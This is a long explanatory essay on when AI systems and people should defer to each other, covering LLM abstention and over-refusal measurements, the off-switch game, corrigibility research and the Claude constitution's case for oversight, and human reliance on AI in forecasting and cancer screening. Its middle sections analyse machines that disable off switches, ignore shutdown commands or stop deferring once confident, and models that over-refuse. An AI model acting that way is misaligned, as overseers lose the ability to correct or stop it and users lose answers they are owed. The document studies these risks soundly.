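Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a separate probe to decide which answers to show. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other kinds of abstention training. The gain over TruthRL is modest, since the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But a developer can adjust the probe's threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's answer rate hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language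 Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows how to set such a threshold so that the error rate among the answers given very probably stays below a chosen limit, as long as later questions resemble the ones used to set it.

This complicates the case against scoring models on accuracy, because rewarding a model for guessing does less harm if a separate check determines whether the user sees the guess. But the probe needs access to the model's internal states, which people who use a company's model over the internet don't usually have.

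### Declining too often

People without that access can still change the instructions. The simplest change is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but it may then refuse questions it could have answered (*over-refusal*). Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured over-refusal by asking models for their best guess after they declined to answer.

Their own method, I-CALM, asks the model for its confidence, gives it five principles, such as always telling the truth, and states how each response will be scored. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 100 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The scores in the last two columns give no points for declining and are calculated from unrounded figures.

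| Instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 45 | 52 | 3 | −6 | −110 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 16 | −24 |

With the simple instruction, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%, but the model gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right. With I-CALM it gave 81% of them, though 36% of its answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues regard the simple instruction as too cautious, and I-CALM was better at separating answers worth giving from those worth withholding. For this model, however, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM.

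Whether the model declined too often depends on how bad a mistake is. If mistakes carry no penalty, it should always answer. At a penalty of 1, the two cautious methods tie, and at a penalty of 3, only the simple instruction scores above zero. I-CALM's announced payoffs make answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence, but only 64% of the model's answers were right. Under those payoffs, the simple instruction would have scored about 45 points per 100 questions and I-CALM about 34.

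However, the simple instruction is unreliable because models differ so much in what they treat as "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, answered 0.2%.

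## When should an AI system defer to people?

An AI system can decline to answer a question when it doubts its answer. If it can also take actions, such as deleting files or booking a hotel, it can propose one and let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine has a good reason to let people stop it if its goal is to give them what they want and it knows that it isn't sure what that is. If the machine is sure, it may no longer have that reason, even if it is wrong about what they want.

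### The off-switch game

In the game, a machine considering an action has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action would be.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose also that the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. The expected values are

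- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10(p − q)

A machine that defers gains 10 if the person allows a good action and loses 10 if the person allows a bad one. Deferring is better than switching off if p, the probability that the action is good, is above q, the probability that the person judges it wrongly. It is better than acting if p is below 1 − q. So, as in the hand-over rule with no penalty for asking, a machine that would otherwise act should defer only when the person is more likely to be right than it is.

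| Chance that the action is good (p) | Chance that the person errs (q) | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the person's answer is no better than a coin toss, so the machine has no reason to wait for it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's best choice for any beliefs it holds and any pattern of human error.

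In their main theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting, however confident the machine is. If the person allows the action, the machine does what it would have done anyway, and if the person refuses, it avoids a mistake.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant called Rob that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of what the booking is worth to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes 60% of the time, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob then gains only 0.5 by asking, and would do better to book without asking if it misheard Alice's answer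 more than about 1.2% of the time.

### When the machine is sure and wrong

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is likely to make a bad decision.

But the machine has to use its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose it gives a certain kind of action a 99% chance of being good, when only 60% of those actions are, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine will act, expecting to gain 9.8 on average, but will gain only 2, when it could have gained 5 by deferring. If only 30% of the actions are good, it will lose 4 on average, when it could have gained 2 by deferring.

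Uncertainty about what people want leads a machine to defer only where it recognises its ignorance, so it will ask in Tom's position but act in Helen's. This matters because language models can confidently repeat the same error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be "difficult to correct".

One response is to make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

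### Should the machine simply obey?

A machine that always obeyed would be easy to stop, but it would also carry out people's mistaken orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give these examples in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which studies a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to work out what a person wants. They prove that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with the right model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying.

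The proof assumes that the robot knows what kinds of thing the person might care about. Milli and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations. Robots that considered some irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones obeyed more often, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

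Suppose a hospital robot chooses medicines only by their price and how quickly they work, because nobody told it that some medicines harm the kidneys. A nurse orders a medicine that is both slower and more expensive than another. The order looks like a mistake however the robot weighs price against speed, so the robot ignores it. Like Paul, the robot doesn't know to ask the question that matters, which here is whether a medicine harms the kidneys.

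Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot treat orders its model can't explain as a sign that the model is incomplete. The robot obeys for a trial period, which was ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model could explain each order taken by itself. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. This improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. The test lets a robot detect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should "err on the side of obedience".

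### A mistake in the goal itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a deeper mistake could pass this test. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows. A robot in this framework might classify a good action and a bad action as the same action. During the trial period, it predicts every order perfectly because it doesn't distinguish the good action, which the person always means, from the bad one. Then it starts acting by itself and always does the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore every shutdown command while its model seemed to be working perfectly.

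Carey's main example is a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine then prefers the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it expects that action to be worth at least 2. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so people would be better off not using the machine.

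Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because obeying would mean giving up what it values at 54. The machine is uncertain about what the person wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it is certain about the part of its goal that is wrong.

If the programmers make the machine shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This gives an average value of 0.9. But if a faulty machine finds a way to avoid the command, it will still do so. Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a machine with the right goal will shut itself down instead of doing anything useful. If the reward only matches what the machine would lose by shutting down, the machine will still avoid the off switch whenever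 doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

Carey concludes that people need a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to check thoroughly, and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove the module, which is hard to arrange. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to keep a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even to their own detriment.

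### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

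| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code but can't say which version the code is for, the user should allow it only when their computer runs version 2, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which can crash the computer. So an AI system can have a reason not to defer even if it has the right goal and the user always reasons well.

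If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could choose correctly every time, and always asking would give an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything the machine knows, and that a machine never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, the machine sometimes defers less when the person becomes better informed, or when the machine can send a slightly longer message.

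This is a good reason to build systems that explain their proposals fully. But full explanations may not be enough if a system is very capable, because it could have far more relevant information than a person could read or understand.

### A machine with nothing left to learn

A machine that defers to people because it has something to learn from them may stop deferring once it has learned it. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this objection. Suppose a machine thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. If they try to shut it down, it should infer that it has been pursuing the wrong goal, and let them. But it could do better by watching people until it knows the right goal and then pursuing that goal itself. It would then have no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist being shut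 down now so that it can finish learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed part of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn about the person's preferences only from whether the person uses the off switch. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

Two simple fixes fail. We could build the machine to believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, but then it would learn nothing from their attempts to stop it either. Or we could give it doubts that no evidence can resolve, but it would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, much as if it were certain.

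A natural reply is that people should be glad to let a machine act if it really has learned what they want. The objectors largely agree, and say that most of the problem would be solved if we knew how to give a machine starting assumptions that reliably led it to the right values. The dispute is about the case where we get those assumptions wrong, and the machine finishes learning with the wrong goal but is as confident as if it had the right one.

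Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

There are good reasons to expect mistakes in the machine's starting assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people's preferences affect their behaviour in much more complex ways than the standard models allow. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some values can't be measured against each other to suggest that there may be no single scale of value to learn. Milli and colleagues recommend giving the machine a wider range of possibilities, which makes a wrong conclusion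 less likely. But like a KWIK learner, the machine can still go wrong if the truth isn't among them.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes from this literature that a machine has less incentive to defer if it is overconfident or people are irrational, and that this incentive also depends on the machine's other sources of information.

### Deferring even when confident

Some researchers have therefore looked for kinds of deference that don't depend on the machine's doubts. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game. ("Corrigible" agents let people correct them or shut them down.) As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, Nayebi's method ranks the machine's goals *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. If keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, no gain on the task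 can justify disabling the switch, whether the machine's p is 0.6 or 0.99.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. This would be useful because the off-switch result applies only to machines that already aim to satisfy people's preferences, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine has this aim. *The Veto Variable* describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that deference may become a stable habit if developers train a system by rewarding it for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown.

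Askell and Carlsmith make a less mathematical case in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The document asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight above its other values, including its broader ethics, during the current period of AI development. The main reason is that training is imperfect, so models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". Claude should therefore not undermine oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

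This argument is about unrecognised ignorance. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it is uncertain about a particular action. Here, the reason to defer is that training sometimes produces models with flawed values, and such a model may be as confident as one with good values. The nurse with 300 fridges had the same kind of reason to check all her thermometers.

Askell and Carlsmith compare four cases:

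| | Model doesn't undermine oversight | Model undermines oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People may lose a little | Things may go well, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

Suppose that supporting oversight loses 1 unit of value if the model's values are good and prevents a loss of 1,000 units if they are bad. Supporting oversight is then worthwhile if the chance of bad values is above about 0.1%. I made these numbers up, but the argument works whenever the possible disaster is large compared with the loss from supporting oversight and the chance of bad values isn't negligible. That chance should be estimated from what people know about training, not from the model's own view of its values, because a model with bad values could rate the chance at nearly zero and conclude that it needn't defer.

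A flawed model might also find a reason to reject the whole argument. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, whether or not it accepts their reasoning.

### What if the overseers are wrong?

A capable system may know better than the people overseeing it. If its 99% confidence is accurate and people err 10% of the time, deferring lowers the average value of each action by 0.9. That loss is small in the example, but if the action were distributing a vaccine during an epidemic, a mistaken order to stop could lead to many deaths.

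Askell and Carlsmith accept that supporting oversight could have a downside, and write that they "feel the pain of this tension". They answer that people can't yet verify which systems have good enough values and judgement to be trusted. I think this is a strong answer. Ideally, a system would resist only when it knew better, but it can only follow that rule by resisting when it *thinks* it knows better, and a system with bad values might then resist too. The answer will weaken as people get better at telling trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones.

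The answer also works best when stopping is safe. Switching off was worth 0 in the game, but stopping halfway through surgery can be worse than finishing or never starting. Askell and Carlsmith make this point and advise Claude to raise concerns before it begins a task.

Overseers might also have bad intentions. The constitution reduces this danger by distinguishing support for oversight from obedience. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent. But if an appropriate overseer tries to stop Claude, it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. So overseers can stop Claude from acting, but they can't count on it to carry out every order.

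This protection is incomplete because oversight includes retraining, and someone who can retrain a model might turn it into one that would help. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that an AI which always submitted to its developers would be dangerous, since its good behaviour would depend on theirs. They therefore limit the priority to legitimate oversight. It doesn't apply if someone has stolen the model, or if a group inside Anthropic is bypassing the company's official decision-making.

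But Claude then has to judge whether its overseers are legitimate, and it could be confidently wrong or deceived. Socrates had the same difficulty with choosing a helmsman. Without the exception, a stolen model would support the thief's control, but the exception could also give a mistaken model a reason to resist its proper overseers. The constitution's more general advice to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action should limit the harm from a wrong judgement. The exception also offers little protection if the company's official decisions are bad.

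### Evidence for more independence

If people can't tell from an AI system's confidence whether it deserves more independence, they need other evidence. Askell and Carlsmith mention the system's track record and direct checks on its intentions and abilities. They expect to extend Claude's independence gradually, depending on the type of situation and the risk.

Disagreements between a person and a machine could be especially informative about the machine's reliability. Suppose the person judges actions correctly 90% of the time, and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. A machine that is right 99% of the time will be right in about 92% of their disagreements, while one that is right only 60% of the time will be right in about 14%. A few dozen disagreements would usually be enough to tell these two machines apart, even if both reported 99% confidence.

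When a person stops an AI system from acting, nobody sees what the action would have done, so someone has to find out in another way whether the person or the system was right. Independent experts could review such cases, or developers could simulate the action, but both methods may miss effects that would have appeared in practice.

Ruling out rare disasters takes much more evidence than ruling out common errors. A system that fails once in every 1,000 cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. Completing 3,000 cases without a failure is therefore only moderately good evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It provides little evidence about how the system would handle new kinds of case, or how it would behave in real use if it acts differently when it detects a test.

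Developers could also test how a system behaves when it is confidently wrong by giving it convincing but false information, letting it start on a harmful action, and seeing whether it allows people to stop it. A system that accepts correction in many varied tests is safer to trust with more independence, because people could still correct some mistakes that its record hadn't revealed. Studying the system's internal workings might reveal flawed goals that haven't yet affected its behaviour.

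People can't check everything a busy system does, so they also have to decide what to check. *The Oversight Game* treats this as a separate problem from learning what people want. If a system has a good record on a routine task where mistakes are easy to undo, people could let it work alone on that task and spend their time checking actions that are unfamiliar or hard to reverse.

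## When should people defer to an AI system?

The hand-over rule applies to people as well as machines. If an AI system is more likely than Tom to be right about a case, and asking it is easy, he should use its answer instead of his own. People are now less reliable than AI systems on some tasks. Forecasting is a good example because everyone eventually finds out who was right.

### Professionals and bots

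The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. It compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question, which on a yes-or-no question is like having given 60% instead of 49% to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points, which is like 60% instead of 59.8%. Luck could easily explain a gap that small.

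Most people forecast much worse than these professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that language models now forecast better than the average member of the public. So if someone with no special skill has a different election forecast from a good bot's, they should usually adopt the bot's. They still have to choose the bot carefully, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

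In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another forecasting test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the test's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are unlike the ones decision-makers bring to forecasters. It also suspects that some systems mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but a good record on one kind of question may still not carry over to another. In spring 2026, Metaculus found the bots ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

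The professionals also beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the two teams make different mistakes, a professional should combine her forecast with the bots' instead of deferring to them, just as a judge should combine her own opinion with an equally good adviser's.

### What a person has to know

To apply the rule, a person first needs a track record for the system that covers cases like hers and that somebody has checked. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-prediction program before anybody had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't noticed, because each saw the alerts one patient at a time.

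Even a carefully measured track record can go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when researchers tried it at 12 sites, because the new cases differed from the earlier ones.

A track record shows how often a system is right on average, but a person deciding whether to defer also needs to know how likely it is to be right in her case. For that, the system's confidence has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose confidence is well calibrated but separates them poorly. The model is wrong 25% of the time, and to get that down to 5%, a user would have to discard more than half of its right answers.

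Finally, she needs a fair view of her own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated themselves relied too little on an AI system's advice. Helen might reject a model's correction, just as she might reject Ruth's.

### What models know and what users think they know

A model's confidence helps only if it reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three now-old models. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities behind its answers, which the participants couldn't see.

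The models' confidence scored 75% to 78% for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The participants' estimates scored about 59% to 60%, only slightly better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the participants also thought the models were right more often than they actually were. Longer explanations made participants trust the answers more without helping them tell which were right.

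People were less confident in an answer when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's calculated confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, so nobody had used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

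But better estimates didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. Like Tom, they could recognise the doubt, but the experiment gave them no equivalent of the pharmacist to ask.

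### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the system and to hurt when the system was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and pairs did better when they had to create something.

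A likely reason is that people who are better than the system at a task can also tell when it has gone wrong, whereas people who are worse will mostly overrule it when it is right. The experiments were all published by mid-2023, so they used much weaker systems than today's. As systems improve, adding a person hurts performance on more tasks.

A later trial that Sánchez reviews had a similar result. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better on these cases by copying its answers, but someone else had already questioned the patients and written down what mattered. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from using GPT-4.

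AI did help doctors in colonoscopy. In one trial, a program that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. Sánchez suggests that colonoscopy differs from diagnosis in how easily a doctor can check the output. A doctor can quickly look again at a marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The explanation fits Goldman's point that a novice can sometimes verify an answer he couldn't have produced, and it suggests that people who can't verify an answer should either follow the system or ask somebody else, rather than adjust its answer by intuition.

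People may also follow a system when it is wrong, a danger often called *automation bias*. In another experiment in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

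Training may not prevent people from following wrong AI advice. Wrong suggestions from a language model misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, though the study had no untrained group for comparison. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert instead of an AI, it did about as much harm.

### Borrowed confidence

Using AI can also distort people's view of their own ability, and they need an accurate view to decide when to defer. In a synthesis of research up to March 2026, Koch argues that AI improves what people produce faster than it improves what they understand, and that people judge themselves by what they produce. Koch rejects the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect stronger. The paper is one researcher's interpretation of the studies and doesn't combine their results statistically.

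The main evidence comes from two preregistered studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, on logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4. Low scorers no longer overestimated themselves more than high scorers did. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's insight changed, because if AI makes people's scores more alike, their errors in estimating those scores will tend to become more alike too.

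Koch also describes a randomised experiment, *As confidence aligns* (2025), in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the system was gone. Someone who has worked with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which expressed 98% confidence in nearly everything, might therefore become surer of her own answers without getting any better at answering.

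A person who defers to an AI system may also become worse at the task herself. In a field experiment with 994 students, those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning reduced this harm. There is weaker evidence that skilled professionals are affected too. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% afterwards. That study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

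These findings imply that a person who rightly defers to an AI system today may lose some of the skill she needs to notice when the system starts to fail. Koch recommends that people commit to an answer before they see the system's, which gives them regular evidence of how well they do without it.

### Who reads the mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of about 106,000 women that compared this procedure with one in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and decided how many radiologists would read it.

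- With a score from 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- With a score of 10, which 7.2% of examinations received, two did.
- For roughly the riskiest 1%, the radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. The system also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning the marks on. They always made the final decision, and they called back only 39% of the women in the riskiest group. They also used information that the system lacked, since 169 of the 1,110 women they called back had reported symptoms.

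| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which counts a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it before the next screening or within two years. The radiologists deferred to the system about where to look hardest but decided about each woman themselves. They found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

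The gain may be smaller than it looks. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer cancers found afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might not have surfaced until after the trial's follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

Suppose a mammogram shows a cancer, but the system gives it a score of 3. Only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist knows the score is low. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones. But when the system has missed a cancer, the same influence makes the radiologist more likely to miss it too. In a small experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers typically found 71% of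 such cancers without AI and 39% with it. However, the test contained unusually many AI errors, and across the whole Swedish trial the benefits outweighed any such losses.

Such errors may make up a large share of the remaining errors. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, only about 45% of the cancers found between screenings had received the top score. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read each of the other scans, although some of those cancers were probably not yet visible.

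Neither the radiologist nor the system can report a cancer that both have missed. In the trial, these misses came to light through later diagnoses, about 82 of them in the AI group. The diagnoses came too late to help those women at screening, but they gave the programme a count of its missed cancers that didn't depend on anybody's confidence. Radiologists can also go back to the old images to learn which cancers they could have seen.

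### Who checks the prescription

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and says that it isn't an endorsement.

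Here people defer more as the system's record grows. The early stages are good at finding common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients, and there would almost certainly be one among the first 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 was affected. After that, a physician would see the mistake only if the case were in the weekly sample.

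The physician also has to recognise the mistake. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. Even a reliable agreement rate wouldn't show who was right when the physicians and the system disagreed, or how often they agreed on a mistake.

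Suppose an AI system that chooses acne treatments never asked patients whether they were pregnant, although some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. A physician who always asked would notice that the question was missing from the record, but another might approve the cream because it was a familiar treatment for the complaint, as staff on Dora's ward accepted the usual dose of paracetamol. The second physician would be more likely to notice the omission if he decided on a treatment himself before looking at the system's choice.

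The weekly sample can reveal problems that begin later, for example after a software update. If the physician draws it at random, it will include prescriptions that nobody had reason to doubt. But the short list of treatments probably helps more with errors that neither party suspects, because it limits the harm even if nobody notices them. Asking patients a few weeks later how their skin was would also test the system and the physician together, as later diagnoses did in Sweden.
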